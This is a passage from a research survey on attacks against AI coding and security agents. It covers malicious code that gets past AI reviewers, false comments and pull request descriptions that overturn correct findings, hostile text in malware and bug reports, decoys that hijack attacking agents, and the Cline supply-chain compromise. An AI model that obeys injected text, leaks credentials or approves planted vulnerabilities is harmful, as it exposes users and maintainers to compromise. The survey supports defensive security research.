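The tester offered almost no defence, because an extra function that doesn't change the program's answers doesn't make a test fail. With one-time access, the function disappeared only when the code failed for some other reason and the coder wrote a new version. This happened much more often with two weaker models, Code Llama and Mistral, because their coders made more mistakes, and only about a quarter of the functions survived in those teams.

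The reviewer did far better, although its instructions were to check for correctness, not security. But it needed about seven model calls per problem, compared with two for the coder and tester. The attack caused many of these calls, because each rejection led to a new version that the attacker altered again. A team under this attack keeps out the malicious function but never gets a clean solution. The result also depended on the model. With Code Llama or Mistral, the function survived in about 95% of cases when the attacker had continued access.

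Bowers and colleagues then added a security agent to the coder and tester. It checked the final code once, using one extra call per problem, and reduced the function's survival rate to 0% while accepting 99.19% of clean solutions. The comparison with the reviewer is slightly biased towards the security agent, because the malicious code in this test also included a command that ran the function, which made it more conspicuous. The count of one extra call also excludes the work of replacing rejected code.

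The security agent sometimes let a malicious function through when plain-language comments misled it, but not when the code was merely scrambled to make it hard to read. With a comment falsely describing the function as inactive, the agent let it through in 2.44% of cases. Adding a second such comment, about a line that the function relied on, raised this to 43.09%. The most effective comment contained worked examples of how to judge code, many of them with the wrong verdict, and the agent let the function through in 71.95% of cases.

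All three models were small, and each problem fitted into a single function. In a real project, the reviewer has to search thousands of lines, but the inserted code would also have to work with the code around it. The attacker in this experiment could already change code between the coder and the reviewer. Someone with that access may also be able to change it after the last check, where no reviewer would see it.

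### Why a reviewer can be argued with

Comments don't affect how a program runs, but they help a reviewer understand what the code is for and what the rest of the program guarantees. If an attacker adds a comment saying that a missing safety check is done elsewhere in the program, the reviewer has to find that check or accept the claim. The attacker can do this without giving the reviewer any instructions, whereas a hostile instruction file contains explicit directions about what to overlook.

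*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) measured how easily code comments can overturn a correct finding. The researchers had a model write functions with a common flaw in which a program uses a memory address that may be empty. Four AI systems for finding vulnerabilities then examined the code. Whenever a system found the flaw, the attacking model read its explanation and wrote comments to rebut it, revising them up to five times. These comments reversed 91% to 100% of the correct findings, depending on the system. A fixed comment that called the address safe reversed only 3% to 17%.

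The attacker's advantage therefore came largely from reading the reviewer's reasons. A review agent that posts detailed explanations on a public pull request gives attackers the same help. The four systems used small or old models, the most capable of which was GPT-4o, so the attacks would probably succeed less often against current reviewers.

One of the systems has agents debate each finding, which is meant to reduce false alarms. A researcher agent looks for flaws, an author agent defends the code, and other agents weigh the arguments. Comments that made false claims about the code defeated this system in all 105 cases. In 70% of them, the researcher agent accepted the false claim. In the rest it objected, but the author agent defended the code, in effect arguing for the attacker's claim, and the deciding agents sided with the author agent.

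Instructing the systems not to trust comments left the attack's success rate above 90% on three of the four. The systems often acknowledged the warning but still used the comment in their reasoning. Using a separate model to remove every comment it could not confirm from the visible code cut the success rate to below 3% on every system. However, Wu and Nita-Rotaru did not let the attacker adapt to this filter, which would presumably also remove honest comments about other parts of the program.

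Pull request descriptions cause the same problem. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,062 pull requests that undo real security fixes, with 15 styles of misleading description. Claims that reviewers could not check, such as that the team had already approved the change, misled them most. Reviewers were better at rejecting claims that the code contradicted. When a claim of earlier approval led GLM-5, an open-weight model, to approve a change, it rejected the identical change under other descriptions more than 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the most resistant of the eight models tested.

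The gap between strong and weak models is partly due to how Melo and colleagues selected the test cases. They kept only pull requests that had fooled Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano, then included both models in the comparison, so those two scored lower than they would have on an unselected set.

Each description in that test had one chance to succeed, but a real attacker can practise on a private copy of the review system. *When AI Agrees Too Much* tested this approach with 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 projects. After up to ten revisions of the description, 32 of them passed review by Claude Code or CodeRabbit, a commercial review service. Four had already passed with a neutral description, so persuasion accounts for at most 28. Stock phrases that appealed to authority or called the code correct didn't help, and sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious. When the researchers repeated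 the reviews that had let vulnerabilities through, Claude Code approved the code again in 76% of cases and CodeRabbit in 66%. The models in that test were also older than today's, but an attacker can rehearse in the same way against newer ones.

### Malicious users and compromised agents

The reviewers in these experiments were honest but could be fooled. In *Shadows in the Code*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied pipelines in which the user or some of the agents are hostile. They tested ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse (which recruits agents to suit each task), all running on GPT-4o mini. In each of 480 cases, the user asked for an ordinary program, such as a calculator, and an attack called IMBIA tried to hide harmful behaviour in it, such as recording the user's keystrokes.

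In the first scenario, a malicious user asks honest agents to include the harmful behaviour. This is misuse rather than prompt injection, because the user has the authority to give instructions. In the second, an honest user relies on a pipeline in which an attacker has rewritten some agents' standing instructions. This is closer to task hijacking, but those instructions carry more weight with an agent than hostile text in an issue or a web page. The success rates therefore don't estimate how often a stranger could hijack such a pipeline.

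The defence, Adv-IMBIA, is text that forbids harmful code. The researchers added it to the agents' standing instructions when the user was malicious, and to the user's request when agents were compromised.

| Framework | Malicious user, no defence | Malicious user, with defence | Compromised agents, no defence | Compromised agents, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 93% | 20% | 71% | 26% |
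| MetaGPT | 45% | 5% | 84% | 77% |
| AgentVerse | 71% | 22% | 45% | 3% |

The paper gives only the reductions, such as 73% for ChatDev with a malicious user. These are almost certainly percentage points, because the paper also reports a 72% increase in ChatDev's rejection rate, which started at 1.7%. A relative increase of 72% would have added only about one point. The table's rates with the defence therefore treat the reductions as percentage points.

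According to Wang and colleagues, MetaGPT resisted malicious users because only its first agent sees the user's request, whereas ChatDev and AgentVerse pass it to every agent. The same design may explain why the defence barely helped MetaGPT when agents were compromised, since a warning in the user's request would not have reached the later agents directly. AgentVerse coped best with compromised agents, possibly because its agents discuss the work in groups and no single agent controls a whole phase. The researchers did not test these explanations by changing one feature at a time, and the frameworks differ in many other ways.

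They also varied which agents were compromised. In ChatDev, the attack almost never succeeded when only the design agents were compromised. The most damaging single phase to compromise was testing in ChatDev and coding in the other two frameworks. ChatDev's testing phase includes a programmer that can still change the code, so a compromised testing phase can add malicious code as well as overlook it. Compromising every agent was never the most effective attack. The researchers suggest that agents hesitate because the user's task conflicts with the hidden one, and that accumulated harmful content may trigger the model's safety training.

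A defence against a malicious user worked best when applied to the design agents in MetaGPT, the testing agents in ChatDev and the coding agents in AgentVerse. Protecting only the most important agents worked nearly as well as protecting all of them. In MetaGPT this makes sense, since the design phase includes the only agent that receives the user's request. However, the paper does not report how the defence affected legitimate requests. A language model classified the programs as malicious or not, and its classifications matched those of human evaluators in 86% of cases.

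### Can a team's structure contain a faulty agent?

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined ordinary mistakes rather than hidden malware. The study put one faulty agent into each of six systems that ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and worked on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. The average score, out of 100, fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams, where all agents talk to each other, and 23.7 in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next. The average loss was largest in programming, at 22.6 points.

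Besides their chain of command, the hierarchical teams had the advantage that several agents worked on the same problem and an agent above them compared their answers. In the linear teams, the faulty agent was the only one writing code. With two systems per structure, the study can't separate the effect of hierarchy from that of having a second answer. The example pipeline has an orchestrator but only one coder, so it might not be as resilient as the hierarchical teams in the study.

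A hierarchy also depends on the agents at the top. In two of the systems, a fault in the agent that assigned the work reduced programming scores by four to five points more than a fault in the agent that carried it out. This difference is small for a benchmark of 164 problems, but it is plausible that faults in the assigning agent do more damage, since other agents are supposed to follow its assignments.

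Huang and colleagues tried two remedies, instructing every agent to challenge the work it received and adding an inspector that read and corrected all messages between agents. In a linear team of an analyst, a coder and a tester, a faulty coder reduced the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. The two remedies together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. The faulty agent did not try to persuade the inspector, though. In one of the study's examples, a comment saying that a bug had been fixed was enough to make the other agents overlook the bug.

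### Malicious changes in whole repositories

Tests on small programming puzzles are a poor guide to how well a reviewer can find one bad line in a large project. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 14 widely used C and C++ libraries. One agent planted a flaw that could make the library access memory incorrectly, and provided an input that triggered a crash. A second agent reviewed the change and repaired any defect it found. The researchers then ran the same input on the reviewed code. They counted the attack as surviving if the library still crashed in the same kind of way, whatever the reviewer had concluded.

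The attacker worked in three settings. In the simplest, it had a normal maintenance task and no access to the project's real fix. In the second, it could see the real fix and submit a change that resembled it. In the third, it altered at least two changes in a real series of 50 to 199 changes, and the reviewer had to examine the whole series. The table shows the share of working attacks that each reviewer failed to catch.

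| Setting | Attacks | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol | Survived all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance task only | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0 attacks |
| Real fix available | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 11 attacks |
| Long series of changes | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% | 17 attacks |
| All settings | 1,088 | 14.3% | 10.9% | 9.2% | 28 attacks |

The amount of surrounding code alone seems to affect whether a reviewer catches an attack. Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed 143 of the attacks twice, once with the full series and once with only the altered changes and those that depended on them. It caught 80% with the full series and 90% with the shorter version. In more than a third of its misses in long series, it had never opened or displayed any of the planted lines. This is a reason for maintainers to have agents review changes as they arrive instead of in large batches,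 although a reviewer may need to see changes together to spot a flaw split between them.

When the attacker could see the real fix, most of the attacks that survived were repairs that left the original flaw partly in place. They often left out the regression test, which checks whether an old bug has returned. The two Claude reviewers missed about a third of the attacks without this test, but at most 5% of those that kept it. An ordinary program or a maintainer can easily notice a missing test.

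Running the project's existing tests did not help. All three reviewers ran the test suite more often in reviews that missed the attack than in reviews that caught it. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 ran all 22 tests, added many automatically generated inputs, and approved the change because nothing failed. Writing a new test input for the changed code was more strongly linked to catching the attack. Sonnet wrote none in 60% of its misses, compared with 27% of its catches. This doesn't prove that writing test inputs caused the better results, because a reviewer that already suspects code is more likely to test it.

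The three reviewers also failed in different ways. The Claude models usually approved the attacks they missed and left the code unchanged, while in 79 of its 100 misses GPT-6-Sol rejected the change but repaired the wrong part of the code. Those 79 attacks would have got through a pipeline that merges the repaired version. Discarding rejected changes would have stopped them and lowered GPT-6-Sol's miss rate to about 2%, but a team can't simply discard a series of 199 changes because one of them looks suspicious.

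The study covers only memory errors, and the attackers could not test their changes on the reviewers beforehand. An attacker who can revise a change after each rejection would probably succeed more often, as in *When AI Agrees Too Much*.

### Second reviewers and false alarms

A team could combine reviewers. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents can replace human inspection, recommends requiring several independent agents to agree, because a coder and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. The *CyberDual* results partly support this. The two Claude models missed mostly the same attacks when the attacker had seen the real fix, but largely different ones in long series of changes. GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Claude Sonnet 5 missed, and fewer than 3% of all attacks got past every reviewer.

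But a second reviewer may also reject more legitimate work. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often their reviewers did this, and Melo and colleagues could not, because they tested only malicious pull requests. High detection rates mean little without the rate of wrongful rejections, since a reviewer that rejected everything would catch every attack.

Some evidence suggests that false alarms are a serious problem. In a separate experiment, *When AI Agrees Too Much* asked six models whether individual files contained a vulnerability. Without any misleading text, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 96% of the vulnerable files, but also 88% of the files in which developers had fixed the known flaw. Some of the alarms on fixed files were justified because the files contained other bugs, but when the researchers checked a sample of these alarms from all six models, 75% were false. Opus 4.5 also identified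 the known flaw in only 54% of the vulnerable files it flagged. These rates don't transfer directly to pull requests, because reviewing a small change is a different task from judging a whole file, and newer models may do better.

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether a reviewer that blocks a malicious pull request also identifies the right vulnerability and accepts a corrected version of the same code. Before letting its reviewer block merges, a team can run a similar test on past changes that turned out to be harmless.

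## Why is the problem worse when agents do security work?

Most of the code a project's own reviewer reads was written in good faith, but a security agent often works on material an attacker created, such as a suspicious server, a malware sample or a misleading bug report. The attacker may expect an AI agent to read this material and can write it with that in mind. A failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm, so they can try again. Hijacking a security agent also gives the attacker more, because an agent that tests or repairs systems needs a shell, network access and often passwords.

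An ordinary coding agent can stop when it finds a strange command in a document, but in security work that command may be the evidence the agent has to examine. A malware analyst has to read such commands, and a penetration tester, who attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses, looks for commands that work. A filter that removed everything suspicious would remove much of the material the agent needs.

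### When the target attacks the tester

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested this danger on CAI, a framework for building security agents. The agent had to check a web server for vulnerabilities, and the server returned a page that presented a disguised command as evidence of a vulnerability. In the paper's main example, CAI labelled the page as data, but the agent still reported that it had found a flaw, worked out what the command did and prepared to run it. The researchers stopped the agent before it ran the command, which would have given the server's owner control of the tester's computer. They suggest that the label made the text look more trustworthy, but they report no test without the label.

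The paper reports a 100% success rate because each of the 14 variants worked at least once. The researchers tried each variant ten times, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 70% to 100% depending on the kind of disguise. Counting variants is a lenient measure, since a variant that worked only one time in three would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

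The researchers then added four layers of defence:

- Containers isolate the agent from the rest of the computer.
- A check on downloaded pages looks for known attack patterns and labels the content as external data.
- Another check blocks the agent from writing certain kinds of disguised script.
- Pattern-matching and a language model screen what goes into and comes out of the agent.

None of 140 attempts succeeded against this combination. But one of the rules looks for a phrase from the researchers' own attacks, and the paper reports no attacks designed to get around the defences. It also claims a false-alarm rate below 0.1% without explaining how the researchers measured it. False alarms matter a great deal for an agent that constantly reads unusual pages. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call the protection fragile because each new model ability could open another route for attack.

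Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI. Rynning, who works for Oracle, discovered and reported the flaw. A company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product, although a dramatic weakness makes the repair look more impressive. The commercial interest is a stronger reason for caution about the 0% after the repair than about the 91.4% before it. The paper also draws conclusions about security agents in general from tests of one framework.

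The AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) presents a later attack on more widely used products. The attack, called Friendly Fire, turned agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI against users who had employed them for defence. According to iMasters' *Claude Code executa binário malicioso quando você pede uma revisão* (2026), Claude Code in auto mode ran an attacker's program while analysing a third-party library, and a single version of the attack worked on four models. This proof of concept shows that a user can be at risk after requesting only a review, but it doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed. The evaluation in which every injection against auto mode failed may not have included this kind of attack.

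### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Criminals and state-aligned hackers already put such text in real malware. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 samples from four malware families that Cisco's security group Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest contained a comment, written for AI tools, that described the script as a harmless prime number generator, although the script had no code for generating primes. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared in nine other scripts from at least four actors.

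The best techniques swayed the analysis in the attacker's favour in only about 35% of Talos's test runs, but a comment takes almost no effort to add and doesn't interfere with the malware.

Some injected text works even if the model doesn't obey it. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asked for help building a nuclear weapon, apparently in the hope that an AI scanner would refuse and stop before it reached the malicious code. The model's safety training helps the attacker in this case if the pipeline treats a refusal as the end of the analysis.

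ESET also mentions a JavaScript package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before it reached the malicious part. *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes malware that tries to make AI-assisted analysis show errors. A pipeline can make all these tricks less effective by treating a refusal, an error or an unfinished analysis as a reason to look more closely.

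Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect such messages because they must be in plain text for the model to read them. He recommends treating text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. A message to an AI analyst is a useful warning sign, but software that uses language models also contains many legitimate prompts.

However, detection has been less reliable in tests. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) cites experiments by Crawford and colleagues with a reverse-engineering agent, which works out what a program does without its source code. Their filter caught all 20 attacks in lists of text extracted from programs, but only 15 of 24 in code that a tool had reconstructed. Adaptive attacks got past it in 13 of 20 cases. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) found no earlier academic work on protecting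 such agents from text inside compiled programs.

### Bug reports that ask for a vulnerability

A repair agent is supposed to act on bug reports from strangers, which gives an attacker a more natural way to manipulate it. The attacker can report that a security check rejects valid input and suggest removing the check. This looks like any other bug report, so a filter for hidden instructions may not flag it.

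In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) generated 51 misleading bug reports for copies of five well-known Python projects, including Django and Flask. They gave the reports to SWE-agent, a research system for repairing code, running on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent proposed a code change for every report, and 46 of the changes (90%) served the attacker's purpose.

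| Attacker's aim | Reports | Attacks that succeeded | Reports flagged by the best filter | Changes with a security comment from Copilot | Changes that failed the project's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Insert vulnerable code | 14 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Attack the CI/CD jobs | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Waste time and computing power | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
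| Total | 51 | 46 | 24 | 30 | 12 |

The 90% includes 13 reports that could only waste resources. The rate for the 38 more dangerous reports was 87%. A success means the agent wrote the harmful change, not that a maintainer merged it. An experienced developer and a security specialist found the reports plausible at first glance, but thought a closer look would expose most of them.

The best filter was o4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model briefly instructed to look for anything suspicious. Specialised safety filters did much worse. Llama Guard flagged none of the reports and Granite Guardian flagged five, probably because an annoyed complaint about a strict security check doesn't resemble the harmful requests these filters usually look for. CodeQL, a code scanner from GitHub, flagged none of the changes. Copilot commented on the security of 30 changes, but only one of its high-confidence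 comments was about security. A person still had to read the comments and decide what to do. Together, o4-mini and Copilot caught 35 of the 51 attacks.

The costs also favour the attacker. Generating a report cost about $0.0003, checking it with o4-mini cost $0.0027, and having the agent attempt a repair cost $0.87. An attacker could therefore generate almost 3,000 reports for the price of one attempted repair. A project can limit its losses by having a person choose which reports go to the agent, or by accepting reports only from trusted contributors.

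Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*. For each of 150 real bugs, they wrote five malicious reports, one for each kind of vulnerability they tested. Every report described the real bug but added a requirement that would make the code insecure. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's change passed the project's tests and contained a working vulnerability. Attacks succeeded in 52.5% of cases with GPT-5-Mini, 54.0% with MiniMax-M2.5 and 48.5% with a DeepSeek model. The agents fixed the bugs about as often as with ordinary reports, so the tests did not reveal the attacks.

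An attacking model revised each report until it worked on a stand-in agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reports prepared this way also worked on other models. But the researchers used the known correct fix to choose which part of the code each report should target, and a real attacker would usually have to guess the target.

Four models then tried to tell malicious reports from ordinary ones. With guidance on what to look for, they were right 62.3% of the time on average. The paper's figures imply that about five in six of the reports were malicious, and that the models caught roughly 55% of those while wrongly flagging only about 2% of the ordinary ones. A filter with so few false alarms would be worth having, but it misses far too much to be the only defence.

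Checking the finished code was no more reliable. The scanner Semgrep flagged 32% to 40% of the successful malicious changes. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was wrong in about a quarter of cases even with the report, the code change and the scanner's findings.

### What 200 attempts can achieve

When attempts take this little effort, even a small chance of success adds up. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of hijacking an agent. The chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

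Real attempts are not independent, so repetition can be much less useful to an attacker. An agent that refuses a text once may refuse it every time for the same reason. In the extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could mean that one agent in a hundred always obeys and the rest never do, so 200 attempts against a single agent would still have only a 1% chance of success. The all-or-nothing results of *GitInject* resembled this extreme. In NIST's hijacking tests, 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to only 80%, while independent attempts would have raised it to nearly 100%.

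An attacker who learns from each failure, as the attacking model in *ALIBI* did, can do better than 87%, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. But if defenders notice an early attempt and block the account or the wording, later attempts become less likely to work.

An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they compromise can also try 200 of them once each. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is two, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all the organisations use the same model and harness, the outcomes are likely to be correlated, so the attack may fail everywhere or work against many of them at once.

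Even if all 140 failed attempts against the CAI defences were independent, they would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 98% of the time.

### Using injection against attackers

Attackers' own agents can also be hijacked, and attackers are using more of them. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the attackers used frameworks built for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The agency said the weaknesses they exploited were not new.

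The report covers AI-assisted attacks in general and doesn't count injections against security agents. But faster and more persistent attacks pressure defenders to automate their own work, which would expose more of their agents to hostile text. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an official at the same agency had warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

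*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) proposed a defence called Mantis, which plants instructions to hijack agents that attack a server. Mantis adds decoys to the server, such as a file service with a deliberately weak login. When an agent breaks into a decoy, the reply includes an instruction that a human visitor would not see. Mantis sends the instruction only after a break-in, which helps to spare honest users. The passive version sends the agent through an endless set of fake folders, which wastes its time and its owner's money. The active version gets the agent to give the defender control of the attacker's computer.

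The researchers tested Mantis against three attacking agents that ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three practice machines rated "very easy", and each set-up had ten runs. Without Mantis, the agents broke into the machines in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent, model and machine. With Mantis, they succeeded in fewer than 3% of runs, and the defence achieved its own aim in about 95%. Easy targets made the test harder for the defence, because an agent that quickly finds the real weakness may never touch the decoy.

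The main experiment compared Mantis with no defence, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the hidden text and how much from the decoy. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies of deception against AI agents include a control group with the same protections minus the deception. The agents in the Mantis tests also had no special protection against injection, and their models are now old.

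Pasquini and colleagues found that planted text worked better when it encouraged what the agent was already trying to do than when it told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. For example, the text could tell the agent that it had almost broken in. The hostile server in the CAI tests exploited the same tendency by offering the agent the vulnerability it was looking for.

The researchers acknowledge that the active version raises legal and ethical problems because it breaks into someone else's computer. A careful attacker can also run the agent in an isolated environment where there is little to take over. The passive version avoids the legal problem, but it would presumably also trap an agent used by a penetration tester the owner had hired.

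Newer traps rely less on injection. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) note that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist it. Their traps require the agent to supply information before it gets something it is trying to obtain. For example, a decoy might require a written explanation of a change before handing over fake credentials. The wording of the explanation helps reveal which model wrote it. On two such traps, the method identified the right model out of 15 at least 90% of the time, and a separate test identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false model name, the agents' writing still provided useful clues. The method helps defenders learn what is attacking them but doesn't stop the attack.

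*Optional Traps* also avoids hidden instructions and uses ordinary fake credentials, so that the defence doesn't depend on how a given model reacts to a prompt. An attacker can still teach an agent to look out for decoys. *Say Shibboleth* cites a test in which an agent identified 97% of open-source honeypots (decoy systems meant to attract attackers) when it had specific clues, compared with 19% without them.

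Recognising a trap may not stop an agent from acting on it, though. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Prinos and colleagues in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. The paper's own system doesn't need the agent to stay fooled, because after confirming that a visitor is an attacker, it sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. A successful attack then damages only the copy.

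## What has gone wrong in real products and projects?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, in which researchers choose the model, the permissions and the attack. Some reports about real products describe compromises, in which an attacker gets into a system that people rely on. Others describe demonstrations, in which researchers attack a working product, usually with their own accounts and test data. The rest identify dangerous configurations that an attacker could use but may never have used.

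News coverage can blur these differences. In December 2025, *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) repeated a warning that one such threat was "already observed in real-world workflows". The security company Aikido had found the risky configuration in real projects, but it had carried out the attack only in a private test.

Of the six main cases below, only the one at Cline was a compromise by a hostile outsider.

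| Case | Kind of event | Route in | What the agent could reach | Harm | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPwnd, December 2025 | Vulnerable configurations and a private test | Issues, pull requests, commit messages | API keys, a cloud token, write access to issues | None in the test, which used dummy credentials | Google fixed its own repository within four days |
| Cline, January to February 2026 | Compromise | The title of a public issue | A shell and a cache shared with the release job | About 4,000 downloads of an unauthorised release | Removed the agent after public disclosure, but left one exposed token active |
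| Comment and Control, April 2026 | Demonstration on three products | Pull request titles, issues, comments | API keys and GitHub tokens | None reported | Anthropic blocked one command, Google added instructions to the prompt, GitHub cited a known limitation |
| Agentjacking, June 2026 | Demonstration, partly at outside companies | False error reports | A developer's passwords, keys and code | The researchers' test code ran at more than 100 companies | Sentry filtered one specific text and declined a deeper fix |
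| GitLost, July 2026 | Demonstration | A public issue | An organisation's private repositories | None, since the data came from test repositories | GitHub already had guardrails, but the attack got past them |
| Novee's attacks, August 2026 | Demonstration on the vendors' own repositories | A public issue | Secrets in CI/CD jobs | A researcher obtained secrets | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released mitigations |

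### How an issue title led to an unauthorised release

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), from the company behind the open-source coding agent, describes a chain of weaknesses that led to the release of 17 February:

1. On 21 December 2025, Cline set up a job in which Claude sorted new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.
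2. An attacker could put instructions in the issue's title and get Claude to run the attacker's code.
3. The job had few permissions on GitHub, but it shared a build cache with the nightly release job. A build cache stores files so that later jobs don't have to fetch or build them again. Code running in the triage job could plant altered files there.
4. The release job would load those files and run them. It had access to the tokens that Cline used to publish its software.
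5. When Cline replaced its credentials on 9 February, it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The exposed token still worked.
6. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The new version also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent, on the user's computer.

Only the second step was prompt injection. The others relied on ordinary weaknesses in permissions, build systems and password handling that security staff knew about long before AI agents existed.

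Another ordinary weakness made the nightly job more valuable to an attacker. The job published only trial versions, but its token could also publish production releases. Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* that npm ties this type of token to a package, and Cline used the same package for both. Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but anyone who held the token could bypass it.

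Khan, the researcher who discovered the flaw, had tested the injection on a copy of Cline's repository. The injected text presented an installation as a routine step before triage, and Claude Opus 4.5 carried it out in every attempt. The model could not inspect the code that the installation would run. Other Claude models resisted injected issues in *GitInject*, so a good result against one set of injected texts does not reliably predict the result against another.

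### Who got in, and when?

*Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise* describes how an outside investigation used an AI forensic tool to trace the break-in to an issue opened on 28 January. The issue's title matched the text from Khan's test, which the attacker had apparently found in public and copied before Khan published his findings. Khan also noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, shortly after the issue was opened. The injected issue is therefore the most likely way in, though the evidence doesn't identify who later used the token.

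Khan had reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried three more times but received only a ticket number. After he published the flaw on 9 February, Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. If Cline had removed them before 28 January, the issue opened that day would have had no agent to hijack.

Cline also received a warning that its clean-up had failed. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they held working Cline credentials, and Khan told Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all of its credentials. Its staff had checked npm's token management page, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token was not listed there. Cline later conceded that it should have investigated more carefully, and called its slow response to the original report unacceptable.

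### How much harm did the release do?

The security company StepSecurity detected the suspicious release at 11:40 UTC, according to a report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. That was 14 minutes after publication, but Cline's corrected version took almost eight hours to appear. In the meantime, npm recorded about 4,000 downloads, according to a StepSecurity figure quoted in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. That is close to the usual number for eight hours, since the package normally had about 90,000 downloads a week. Some downloads come from automatic jobs, so fewer than 4,000 people may have been affected. Microsoft observed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

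Cline maintains that the release delivered no malicious code. OpenClaw, the agent it installed, is a legitimate program, and the rest of the package was unchanged. But developers had not asked for the agent, and the attacker had no right to install it. The harm was small mainly because the attacker chose to publish OpenClaw and not, as the same token would have allowed, a program that stole developers' passwords.

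Cline's editor extensions, which had more than five million installations, were not affected. The same job had exposed their publishing tokens, but Cline had successfully replaced them.

Cline has since stopped its release jobs from using the cache. It also added support for OpenID Connect, which allows publishing to npm with temporary credentials. A stolen temporary credential would probably have expired long before 17 February. But an attacker who could still run code inside the release job might use one before it expired, so Cline also had to stop those jobs from using the cache.

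### PromptPwnd: a warning 17 days earlier

In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman reports that Aikido found workflows that put strangers' text into a prompt and gave the agent both powerful tools and secrets. At least five Fortune 500 companies had such workflows. Cline created its triage job with the same dangerous setting that news coverage of Aikido's findings had described 17 days earlier.

Aikido's detailed example was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, where an agent sorted incoming issues. The agent could run only a few approved commands, but one of them could edit issues. In the test, the agent used that command to copy its API key and GitHub token into the text of the issue, where any visitor could have read them. A short list of permitted commands therefore gives little protection if one of them can publish text and the agent can read secrets.

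The researchers ran this attack on a private copy of the repository with test credentials. Aikido nevertheless calls it the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise CI/CD pipelines. The attack worked, but the test does not show that anyone had used it against a real project.

Codex's GitHub action, like Claude Code's, ignores users without write access by default. An owner would have to relax that rule and weaken a second setting to make the Codex action vulnerable. Cline had relaxed the rule for Claude Code, presumably because a triage agent that ignores outside users would be of little use to a public project.

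### Comment and Control: one method, three vendors

In April, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) showed that the same method worked on products from three vendors: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Each agent read hostile text on GitHub, looked for credentials on the machine where it ran, and published them on GitHub, so the attacker did not need a server to receive them.

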